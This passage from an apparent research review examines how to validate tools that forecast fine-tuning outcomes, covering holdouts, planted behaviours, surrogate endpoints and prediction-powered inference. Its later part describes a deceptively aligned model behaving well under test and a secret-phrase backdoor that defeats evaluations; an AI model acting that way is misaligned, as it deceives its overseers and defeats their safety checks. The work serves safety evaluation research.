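| C | 60 | 53.3 | −6.7 |
| D | 70 | 50.0 | −20.0 |

The typical error rises to 15 points and the correlation falls to −0.98, which is negative because leaving out a high-scoring source lowers the average of the rest. A second tool with a typical error of four points on every source, seen or unseen, would do worse than the first tool on the random split but much better on this test.

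Anugraha, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *ProxyLM*, found this kind of reversal when forecasting translation quality. They compared a method that used only descriptions of the datasets and languages with one that also used the scores of four proxy models, which were either smaller than the target model or not yet fine-tuned. For the translation model NLLB on Indonesian regional languages, the method without proxy scores did better on a random split, with a typical error of 1.11 points compared with 1.56. When the test used a language left out of training, its error was 8.28 points, compared with 3.79 for the method with proxy scores. A developer who relied on the random split would have chosen the method with more than twice the error on a new language. In a test on translation to and from English, the error of one polynomial regression rose from 15.6 points to 236 on a 100-point scale.

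The number of families limits how much a grouped test can show. Errors on related datasets tend to be similar, so 370 test runs don't amount to 370 independent results. If each family has m runs whose errors correlate at c, then n runs give about as much information about the average error as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,c}$$

independent runs. For ten families of 37 runs and a c of 0.5, that is 370/19, or about 19.

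*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) accounts for related runs in a similar problem, inferring what kind of data a finished LoRA model was trained on. The test holds out both seeds of a dataset together, and one of its confidence intervals comes from resampling whole datasets instead of single runs. TuneAhead's published intervals come from an ordinary bootstrap, and they would be too narrow if that bootstrap treats related runs as independent.

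### What each kind of holdout would justify

Researchers can leave out things other than datasets. The table lists the main options, roughly from easiest test to hardest, although the order will vary between tools.

| Left out of the predictor's development | What a good result would justify |
|---|---|
| A family of datasets | Forecasts for new data sources, with a familiar model, training method and outcome |
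| A behaviour | Forecasts of a behaviour for which the tool has no past cases |
| A base model | Forecasts for a new model without first collecting runs on it |
| A training method | Forecasts that carry over from, say, LoRA to full fine-tuning or DPO |
| All models above a certain size | Forecasts for models larger than any in the collection |

In a real run, more than one of the dataset, model and training method can be new. A predictor that does well in separate tests on new datasets and new models may still fail when both are new.

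For new behaviours, the closest evidence comes from detectors that look for violations in a language model's internal activity. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) scores them by the chance that a random violation gets a higher rating than a random harmless case, so guessing scores 0.5. The detectors scored 0.78 to 0.98 on the kinds of data they were built for. Those built only on tests of compliance with rules averaged 0.55 on seven safety benchmarks, and those built on the safety benchmarks scored about 0.3 on finance and law, worse than guessing. These detectors don't predict training outcomes, but a behaviour predictor that relies on similar internal signals could fail in the same way. A test that leaves out one kind of bad advice but keeps five others would not reveal this failure.

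#### New base models

Luo and colleagues also tested TuneAhead on two other models, with 400 fine-tuning runs of Llama-3-8B and 450 of Qwen2-0.5B. The typical errors were 5.02 and 3.75 points, and about three quarters of the forecasts were within three points of the actual score. But they trained a new predictor for each model on that model's runs. They describe the results as evidence of "framework portability" rather than zero-shot transfer, which would mean applying the original predictor unchanged. They say a developer may still need a small collection of runs for a substantially different model.

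They attribute the larger errors to the smaller collections. That is plausible, but the two models may also be harder to predict. Rebuilding the original predictor from only 400 of its runs would help show how much of the increase in error comes from collection size.

Having to do new runs also reduces the compute a predictor saves. In the paper's example, ten runs take about 30 GPU-hours. A developer who trained 400 models just to build a predictor would have to skip at least 400 later runs of the same size before saving any compute.

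Even models with the same design can respond differently to the same data. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned ten versions of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their pretraining seed. The fine-tuning data consisted of facts about invented people, cities and countries, and each test question required combining two of those facts. None of the models could answer these questions before fine-tuning. Afterward, their accuracy ranged from 30% to 54%. Some of that spread may come from randomness in the fine-tuning, but a predictor given only the model's design, size and score before fine-tuning would have made the same forecast for all ten.

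Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, report better transfer for a narrower outcome. They predict which texts a model will memorise. A text counts as memorised if the model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduces the next 50 exactly. They train a classifier on a single fine-tuning run. Its inputs are measured on the model before fine-tuning, and include how surprising each text is and how much one training step on it lowers the loss. A classifier built on one source, model family and size could also predict memorisation for other sources, families and sizes.

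This may work because the developer repeats the measurements on each new model, so they reflect how that model responds to the text. Each run also provides labels for up to a million sequences, whereas TuneAhead gets only one score per run. The result is encouraging for predictions about individual examples, but it doesn't show that forecasts of a whole model's score would transfer as well.

#### New training methods and larger models

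All of TuneAhead's runs use LoRA, and Luo and colleagues say that its performance on full fine-tuning remains to be tested. This matters especially for hidden preferences, because the eagle preference described earlier disappeared when researchers trained all the weights. To hold out a training method, researchers would build the predictor on LoRA runs, then test its forecasts of full fine-tuning runs on the same datasets.

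Using a larger model can change the level of an outcome even if the ranking stays the same, as with proxy runs. Borkar and colleagues studied Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that the memorisation rate grows as a power of model size, with an exponent between 0.39 and 0.83. From the smallest model to the largest, the rate rises by a factor of about 4 to 16. A developer who applied the smallest model's rate to the largest would therefore greatly underestimate memorisation, even if the predictor ranked the texts perfectly. The ranking also became less accurate for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models.

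### Examples in a prompt as a substitute for training

A quick way to estimate what a dataset will teach is to put some of its examples in a model's prompt and ask unrelated questions. Models can pick up a pattern from a prompt much as they do from fine-tuning, so this is a reasonable way to predict answers to questions that resemble the examples.

Putting training data in the prompt has predicted surprising effects less well. Emergent misalignment appeared when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, but not when they only put the code in the prompt. Some forms of subliminal learning also appear only after fine-tuning. A developer who relied on this method would have judged these datasets safe.

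*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) later complicated this result by finding that some models become broadly misaligned when the prompt presents harmful answers as behaviour to continue. The effect is weaker when the prompt presents the same answers as material to consult, and it varies with the content and the model. The method's forecast for a dataset can therefore change with the prompt's wording. Unless the developer fixes the wording in advance, they could pick the best one after seeing the results, as researchers did with the coefficient α in *From Data to Behavior*.

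Because plain prompting failed, researchers proposed training models to predict their own generalisation. They fine-tune copies of a model on many datasets and record how each copy answers questions on other subjects. They then train the original model to give those answers when it sees examples from the dataset only in its prompt. If this works, the model can forecast the effect of a new dataset without another fine-tuning run.

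An early experiment used slightly harmful advice on 100 subjects, such as careers and finance. The forecaster was trained on half of the subjects and tested on the other half. A 4-billion-parameter forecaster predicted the rate of misaligned answers better than plain prompting did. A 0.5-billion-parameter one did worse than a baseline that ignored the training data and forecast the average outcome for each set of questions. That baseline is a useful check on any behaviour predictor, because some questions get bad answers from almost every badly trained model.

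The new datasets in this test all came from one family, since they gave the same kind of bad advice on different subjects. A person who had seen a few cases could probably have guessed the rest. The researchers also looked for effects that people couldn't predict, but failed to reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters. It is therefore still unknown how accurately the method predicts surprising effects, which are what make such a tool worth having.

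### The same behaviour taught in different ways

The result of a test with a planted behaviour can depend on how the researchers planted it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 61 small models. Each had one of three planted behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions.

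The researchers taught each habit in seven ways. For six of them, they fine-tuned on example conversations, on documents that mentioned the habit indirectly, or on preference pairs, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh and most realistic way was to change part of the preference data in the model's original training. They adjusted the training so that, within each family of models, the habit appeared about equally often when a prompt called for it. Then they tried to identify the habit from the models' internal activity.

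Some training methods made the habits much harder to identify than others, even though the resulting models behaved alike. The realistic method often produced the habits that were hardest to identify. The ranking of methods usually changed from one habit to another, and it sometimes changed with the base model. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using one of the tools, it made the habit clearly harder to identify in two and clearly easier in two.

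Habits were even harder to identify in student models, which had learned them from a teacher model's answers. One tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity, led to the right answer 41.1% of the time for directly trained models and 16.3% of the time for students. The rate was only 5.6% for students whose teachers had learned from preference pairs.

Szablewski and colleagues tested tools that read finished models, so their figures don't apply directly to a predictor that sees only the data and the base model, though some of the same problems probably do. A dataset of conversations about submarines is easy to recognise, but a teacher model's ordinary answers may contain the planted behaviour in a much less obvious form. Developers should therefore test a predictor on several versions of each planted behaviour, including one where it is part of a normal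 training set. If the predictor finds the behaviour in six versions and misses it in a seventh, the results should identify the version it missed as well as give the 86% average.

### Forecasts registered before the run

Researchers who already know the outcomes can unintentionally inflate a predictor's accuracy by changing a threshold or leaving out a run that doesn't fit. They can rule this out by recording the forecast before training starts. The record should include the exact dataset, base model and training settings, the test that will measure the outcome, the forecast with its range, and the result that would count as a failure. As a similar safeguard, *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* fixed its test questions, data splits and scoring program before training any models, and ran the final evaluation once.

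A paper about emotional support gives an example of how to write forecasts about unseen models. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) registered 11 predictions on 25 May 2026, mostly about models they expected to appear soon. Many concern "advice restraint", a score from 1 to 10 for holding back advice when a user wants to be heard. For Claude Opus 4.8, they predicted a score between 6.8 and 8.2, and said that a score above 8.5 or below 6.5 would refute the prediction. Corrected data later undermined their reason for this forecast, but they kept it as registered.

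Other entries are weaker. One predicts a score of 5 to 7 if the developer continues its usual training, and 7.5 to 9 if it trains specifically against flattery. Outsiders often can't tell which kind of training a company used, so almost any score from 5 to 9 could count as a success. Two others predict that advice restraint will fall in new models from DeepSeek and GLM, yet the same paper reports that it rose in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5. If the predictions refer to those models, they had already failed.

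Huang and colleagues did not lodge their register with a third party, so readers have to trust them about its date. They promised to report every outcome between August and October 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. A developer forecasting its own runs is in a better position, because it knows the data and the training method and may have the result within days. It could send each forecast to an outside body before the run and publish all the forecasts afterwards, including the wrong ones.

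### When the predictor chooses the data

A predictor that works on ordinary data can fail on data it has helped to select. Lin and colleagues' experiments showed that searching for high forecasts can lead to changes that the predictor overrates. Filtering causes a related problem. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples that teach a bad habit, and a tool recognises 900 of them. If the developer removes those 900 and runs the tool again, it finds nothing, because it can't recognise the remaining 100. The tool then forecasts that the filtered dataset is safe, but 100 examples may be enough to teach the habit.

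Testing whether a predictor can guide data filtering requires training on the filtered data. Borkar and colleagues used their memorisation classifier to rank the sequences in a fine-tuning set by predicted risk, removed the top 1%, 5% or 10%, and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B again on the rest. Memorisation fell substantially, with almost no loss in the model's performance.

A filter's effectiveness depends on the data. On fresh samples, the 10% of sequences ranked riskiest included 96.7% of those the model memorised from mathematical web pages, but only 37.1% of those it memorised from chatbot conversations. If removing that 10% did not change which of the remaining sequences the model memorises, it would still memorise nearly two thirds of the conversation sequences it memorised before. Removal could change this, however. To check, researchers can rank the remaining sequences before the second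 run and test whether the ranking still predicts what the model memorises.

TuneAhead's repair of a failed run raises the same issue, because Luo and colleagues don't report a forecast for the repaired run. The score rose, but the example doesn't show that the tool could have predicted the size of the increase.

A fuller test would start with a fixed predictor and a new pool of candidate datasets. The developer uses the predictor to select some, draws others at random, records a forecast for each dataset and then trains a model on it. If the forecasts are accurate for the random group but too high for the selected group, selection is causing the error. The developer should repeat the test after each round of filtering or rewriting, because every round moves the data further from what the predictor was trained on.

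Go/no-go decisions also remove evidence, because nobody learns how a skipped run would have turned out. To estimate how many good runs the tool rejects, the developer has to train some of the rejected ones. Suppose a tool rejects 60 of 100 candidates, and the developer trains six of the 60 at random. If one succeeds, the best estimate is that the tool rejected ten good runs, but one success in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 64%. The developer can narrow that range by training a random share of rejected runs for as long as the predictor is in use.

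## When a predictor may take the place of a training run

A developer can reasonably use an imperfect predictor instead of a training run when the run would cost more than the mistakes it would prevent. Whether a predictor is good enough therefore depends on the decision.

### The expected-cost rule

Let C be the cost of a run, including the tests on the finished model. Let L_P be the expected loss if the developer acts on the prediction alone, and L_R the expected loss if it acts on the result of the run. The developer should skip the run if

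$$C > L_P - L_R$$

L_R is zero if the run would always reveal the right decision. In that case, the developer should skip the run when it costs more than the expected loss from trusting the prediction.

Suppose a trial run costs $2,000, and a tool picks the worse of two datasets 20% of the time, misses 20% of harmful datasets and flags 10% of harmless ones.

A developer uses this tool to choose between two cleaned versions of a dataset. The developer will train on one of them anyway, so checking the choice takes one extra run, which costs $2,000. A wrong choice lowers the model's score by one point on average, a loss the developer values at $5,000. The tool has a 20% chance of choosing wrongly, so the expected loss from trusting it is 0.2 × $5,000 = $1,000. This is half the cost of the extra run, so the developer should skip the extra run.

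The same developer then buys a dataset from an outside supplier and wants to know if it is safe to use. One in 100 such datasets makes a model harmful, and releasing a harmful model would cost $5 million. If the tool passes the dataset, the chance that it is harmful is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.2}{0.01 \times 0.2 + 0.99 \times 0.9} \approx 0.22\%$$

The forecast lowers the expected loss from $50,000 to about $11,200, but that is still more than five times the cost of a trial run, so the developer should still do the run. To replace the trial run, the tool would have to bring the chance of harm below 0.04%, which means catching more than 96% of harmful datasets. Showing that with 95% confidence would take 83 harmful test cases without a miss.

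Tests on trained models also miss some harmful ones. If they miss one in ten, L_R is about $1,120, and the trial run still reduces the expected loss by about $10,000.

The $5 million cost of a harmful release is the least certain number in this calculation. Instead of estimating it, a developer can judge whether a harmful release would cost more than about $900,000, the point above which the trial run is worth its cost. This is usually easier than putting a figure on the harm.

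A developer who skips a training run loses the value of the model if the run would have succeeded. Suppose a successful run is worth $30,000. If the tool gives a 5% chance of success, the expected loss from skipping is $1,500, and at 10% it is $3,000. If the run costs between those two amounts, the developer should skip it at 5% and train at 10%. A small error in the predicted probability can therefore change the decision. The compute savings that TuneAhead reports don't account for losses from such mistakes.

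In pretraining, C can be so large that developers have to accept weak evidence. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model again to try a second corpus would have cost about $2.3 million. A team may reasonably use proxy runs to choose a corpus, even if it would never trust them to clear a dataset as safe.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar decision when they choose what to measure in a drug trial. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as a heart attack or death. Trials that use surrogate endpoints can be shorter and smaller, but a drug may improve the surrogate without helping the patient.

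The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. Survivors of a heart attack who have frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. US regulators approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppress these beats, as Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues recount in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (2000). CAST tested whether suppressing the beats prevented deaths.

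The researchers first gave each patient a drug and kept only the 75% or so whose irregular beats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue with the drug or take a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped giving both drugs. In the final count, as summarised by Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The cause of the extra deaths was still unknown, according to the Heart Rhythm Society's summary, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*.

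Irregular beats did predict death, but the original correlation came from comparing patients with each other, so it wasn't evidence of what would happen when a drug changed the beats.

Ross Prentice, in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), proposed a stricter standard in the same year. A measurement counts as a surrogate only if a test for the treatment's effect on it is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Buyse and colleagues list four criteria for checking this:

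1. The treatment affects S.
2. The treatment affects T.
3. S is associated with T.
4. Once S is known, the treatment gives no further information about T, or f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S), where f is a probability distribution.

The fourth criterion matters most. The drugs in CAST fail it because they reduced irregular heartbeats but more patients died, so they must have affected survival in some other way.

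The criteria are hard to use. The second requires clear evidence that the treatment affects the true outcome, and a researcher who has that evidence no longer needs the surrogate. The fourth requires showing that an effect is absent, and a non-significant test result doesn't establish that. A guideline on trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols*, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

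Buyse and colleagues proposed measuring how well the surrogate predicts the treatment's effect across many trials. In each trial i, let α_i be the treatment's effect on the surrogate and β_i its effect on the true outcome. In its simpler form, the trial-level R² is

$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\alpha_i, \beta_i)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\alpha_i)\,\operatorname{Var}(\beta_i)}$$

The trial-level R² is 1 if the effect on the outcome can be calculated exactly from the effect on the surrogate. A single trial gives only one pair of effects, so it can't show whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome. A separate R² measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome agree across individual patients.

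They tried this on trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, with the time until the disease got worse as the surrogate and survival as the outcome. There were only four trials, so they split the two largest by treatment centre to get 50 units. The trial-level R² was about 0.94, and they accepted the surrogate. In a trial for an eye disease, the surrogate was the change in vision after six months and the outcome was the change after a year. The R² was 0.69, which they judged too low.

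Others set a lower threshold. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, a review of cancer studies, counted a trial-level R² of 0.6 as sufficient. Arguing over the cut-off may be misguided, because even a high R² can leave individual predictions imprecise. For one ovarian cancer trial with 274 patients, the surrogate predicted an effect on survival time between 8% shorter and 53% longer. Some of that uncertainty comes from measuring the surrogate in a few hundred patients. Buyse and colleagues therefore also require a prediction interval narrow enough to separate worthwhile effects from worthless ones, which is much closer to what a developer needs than an R² cut-off alone.

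### Where the comparison with training runs holds

In a training study, the forecast P is the surrogate, the outcome R is the true endpoint, and a change to the data or the training method is the treatment. Like the correlation between irregular heartbeats and death, the usual correlation between P and R over past runs doesn't show that a change which raises P will also raise R.

Perplexity has already failed in this way. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the pretrained model with the better perplexity usually did worse after fine-tuning.

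A trial-level test of a predictor would use many unrelated datasets. Researchers would make the same kind of change to each, such as removing duplicates, and train on each dataset before and after. They would then compare the predicted changes in the training outcome with the actual ones. An R² calculated this way is harder to inflate by including some ruined datasets, because the large differences between datasets cancel out.

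Prentice's fourth criterion also has a direct equivalent. Among runs with the same forecast, the average outcome should not depend on the source of the data or the training method. If Z now stands for those features of the run,

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid P, Z] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid P]$$

Suppose a tool forecasts a score of 60 for a group of runs. The runs that use LoRA score 60 on average, but those that use full fine-tuning average 52. The tool could then replace a LoRA run but not a full fine-tuning run.

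Prentice made the same point about drugs. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for comparing blood-pressure drugs but is unlikely to be one for cholesterol drugs, because a surrogate fails when a treatment affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Similarly, subliminal learning can change a model in ways that any tool judging a dataset by its visible content will miss.

Doctors measure a surrogate outcome after treatment starts, so it reflects an effect the treatment has already had. A forecast made from the dataset alone is more like predicting a drug's effects from its chemical formula. Proxy runs and short probes are closer to true surrogates because they involve some training. A developer should want more evidence for a tool that involves no training, even if its predictions correlate just as strongly with training outcomes.

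In other respects developers are better placed than doctors. They can train two copies of the same model on different data, whereas a doctor can't see how a treated patient would have done untreated. They can also deliberately train harmful models to test whether an alarm works, whereas no ethical drug trial could deliberately harm patients. For small fine-tuning runs, then, a lack of harmful test cases is a poor excuse for not testing the alarm. But the evidence goes out of date sooner, because developers replace their base models and training methods far more often than human physiology changes.

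### Random checks of skipped runs

The developer can't detect the predictor's errors on skipped runs without training a random sample of those runs. A small sample alone gives only an imprecise estimate of how the skipped runs would have turned out, but the developer also has a forecast for every skipped run and can use the sample to correct those forecasts.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this approach prediction-powered inference. Suppose a tool rejects 2,050 datasets, and the developer trains on 50 of them, chosen at random, to estimate the average score that all 2,050 would have produced.

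1. Average the forecasts for the 2,000 datasets that remain untrained. The result is 48.
2. Compare forecasts with actual scores for the 50 real runs. The forecasts average 49 and the scores average 52, so the forecasts are three points too low.
3. Add the three points to the average from step 1, which gives 51.

In symbols, with N untrained datasets and n real runs,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(P_i - R_i)$$

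The 95% interval depends on the scatter of the forecast errors and of the forecasts themselves:

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{P-R}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_P}{N}}$$

Let the errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, the forecasts 11 and the actual scores 12.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts alone | 48 | None that allows for the tool's bias |
| 50 real runs alone | 52 | 48.7 to 55.3 |
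| Both combined | 51 | 49.8 to 52.2 |

Without the forecasts, it would take about 380 real runs, rather than 50, to get an interval as narrow as the combined one. At $2,000 a run, the forecasts save about $660,000. The 50 runs cost $100,000, whereas training on all the rejected datasets would cost about $4 million.

The same calculation works for shares. If R is 1 when a run reaches the threshold and 0 when it doesn't, and P is the stated probability of reaching it, the result estimates the share of rejected datasets that would have succeeded, which shows how much the developer loses because of the tool's caution.

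The estimate is unbiased even if the tool is badly biased, because the real runs measure the bias. A tool with large random errors can make the interval wider, though. If the errors in the example had a standard deviation of 15 points, the combined interval would be plus or minus 4.2 points, compared with 3.3 for the real runs alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) avoids this by adapting to the quality of the predictions. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the method multiplies every prediction by a weight λ:

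$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - \lambda P_i)$$

At λ = 0 the predictions drop out and only the real runs count. At λ = 1 this is the original method.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that a developer could easily break, one of which is that the cases checked with real training runs must be a random sample. If engineers retrain only on the rejected datasets they still believe in, the scores will be unusually high. Both the estimate that combines predictions with real runs and the estimate from real runs alone will then be wrong.

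The other mistake is double-dipping, which means measuring a predictor's errors on data it has learned from. Developers will be tempted to do this because every checked run is also useful for improving the tool. If a developer updates the tool with the 50 results and then uses the same 50 to measure its errors, the errors will look too small and the interval will be too narrow. The developer can instead split the results into parts and forecast each part with a version of the tool that wasn't updated with it. In simulations in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), this brought coverage back close to the intended 95%.

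#### Why random checks can't clear harmful data

Random checks are much less effective for rare harm. Suppose one in 1,000 of the datasets that a tool passes is harmful, and a developer does trial runs on 50 of them. There is a 95% chance that all 50 will be harmless. If the tool also forecasts no harm for them, every measured error is zero, and the formula gives an extremely narrow interval around a wrong answer.

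An exact calculation is less misleading. Fifty harmless results are compatible with a true rate of harmful results of up to 5.8% at 95% confidence. The developer in the outside-supplier example needed a rate below 0.04%. Showing that by random checks would take about 7,500 trial runs with no harmful results, at a cost of $15 million. Random checks are therefore too expensive a way to show that a tool almost never fails, though they can reveal that it has begun to fail often.

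A developer can improve its odds of finding harmful datasets that the predictor passed by checking suspicious cases more often. Suppose it does a trial run on half of the passed datasets whose forecasts were close to the alarm level and on 1% of the rest. To keep the estimate unbiased, it must divide each result by the chance of selection, so a harmful dataset counts as two in the first group and as 100 in the second. A single discovery in the second group would therefore move the estimate a lot. But if the developer checked none of that group, it would never learn about the predictor's errors there.

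*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this that chooses one case at a time. The method favours cases where the predictor is least certain, and it can update the predictor after each result. The estimate remains unbiased as long as every remaining case has some chance of selection. In tests on eight datasets, the method usually beat an earlier one that had to go through cases in a fixed order, accepting or skipping each one. Its advantage over simpler methods, such as uniform random sampling, was less consistent, so a developer may as well start with a simpler one.

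The more practical check for rare harm is to plant harmful datasets in the normal queue without telling the people who run the tool. Each one tests whether the tool still raises an alarm, and a developer can plant as many as it needs. This check can't show how well the tool would detect kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant.

### The dispute over required predictions

*Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, a June 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that developers should be allowed to build a powerful model only if they can predict how it will continue a set of prompts supplied by the government. They would have to predict the probabilities of the next token without running the model and without help from any AI system they couldn't predict equally well. Their average error could not exceed a fixed limit.

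These predictions concern a model that already exists, but the argument for them resembles the one for trusting a training-outcome predictor. The post's author reasoned that nobody could predict a model so precisely without understanding it, so a developer who passed the test would probably know what the model had learned. Companies would also have a financial reason to make their models predictable. The author admitted that the test might be far too strict, since developers probably could not pass it even for a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters.

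The main objection came from Evan Hubinger, who had discussed such tests a few months earlier in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). He argued that success at predicting behaviour in testable cases need not carry over to the cases that matter, which can't be tested directly. In the forum discussion, he imagined a highly capable model that has a hidden goal and imitates web text only because doing so currently serves that goal. A developer could predict its behaviour well by assuming that it is a nearly perfect imitator of web text. The predictions would hold until the model saw a good opportunity to act against its developers, and then fail without warning.

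The proposal's author agreed that passing the test wasn't enough to show that a model is safe, and on 26 June 2023 withdrew the description of it as a "sufficient condition". But they defended it as one test among several. They argued that exact probabilities probably reveal something about a model's internal workings, and that developers would in practice predict a series of gradually stronger models instead of meeting a deceptive superintelligence first. They also suggested asking for predictions after altering the model's internal activity, when knowing the statistics of web text wouldn't help much. In March 2024 they stopped endorsing the proposal because they no longer believed in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model would behave well in training to protect other goals. They had not found an answer to the objection that would hold if such a model did exist.

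Other readers pointed out ways to cheat. A developer could train a model to act stupidly unless the prompt starts with a secret phrase, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests. One reader noted that a developer might correctly predict that its model will cause harm. The author replied that the test was meant to cover predictability, not safety.

Hubinger's objection also applies to predictors of training outcomes, but in a different way. Researchers validate these predictors against tests of trained models. If a dangerous model behaves well whenever someone tests it, the training run and its tests won't reveal the danger, and neither will a predictor that forecasts the test results perfectly. L_P and L_R in the expected-cost rule would then be equally high. The rule would favour skipping the run because the run wouldn't help, but that is no reason to consider the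 dataset safe.

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan makes a more modest proposal that avoids some of these problems. A regulator would describe a new set of tests to a developer, who would predict which ones the model will pass. Poor predictions would be a reason for precautions such as more tests or closer monitoring. This is easier to defend than treating good predictions as a permit, because a developer who can't predict ordinary test results is unlikely to predict rarer behaviour.

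Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the compute used to train it. A regulator might also penalise underestimates of dangerous abilities more than overestimates. Developers would then have a reason to exaggerate every danger, so the regulator would need to look at their reasoning or penalise consistent overestimates as well. Chan concedes that it may be simpler to run a wider range of tests than to ask for predictions.

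### Evidence for each use

The table gives the minimum evidence for each of the three uses of a predictor. The counts refer to independent cases and are based on ordinary sampling error, not an agreed standard.

For choosing data, 30 past choices would be enough to estimate the average regret to within about 0.7 points if regret has a standard deviation of two points. For go/no-go decisions, 100 runs near the threshold would be enough to estimate an error rate of 20% to within about eight percentage points. For clearing data, the 59 harmful cases support a claim that the tool catches more than 95% of such cases, and 200 harmless ones would be enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of 10% to within about four percentage points. A developer with more at stake should use the expected-cost rule to work out the catch rate it needs, as in the example that required 83 cases. Even then, the prediction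 should replace only the trial run, not the safety tests on the final model.

| Use | Metric | Holdout | Number of cases | Continuing checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among datasets | Regret for the top choice and for a shortlist, plus decision accuracy | Whole families of datasets, with targets as close to full scale as the budget allows | About 30 past choices | In one choice out of 20, also train on a randomly chosen alternative |
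| Deciding whether to train | Error and interval coverage near the threshold, and calibrated probabilities of reaching it | New data sources, plus any base model or training method that will be new in use | About 100 runs with forecasts near the threshold | Train a random 2% to 5% of rejected runs and combine the results with the forecasts |
| Clearing a dataset as safe | Missed-alarm rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, weighted by severity | New kinds of harm, new ways of teaching them and new base models | At least 59 harmful cases with no misses, and about 200 harmless ones | Unannounced planted datasets, trial runs on a random sample of passed datasets with extra checks near the cut-off, and full safety tests on the final model |
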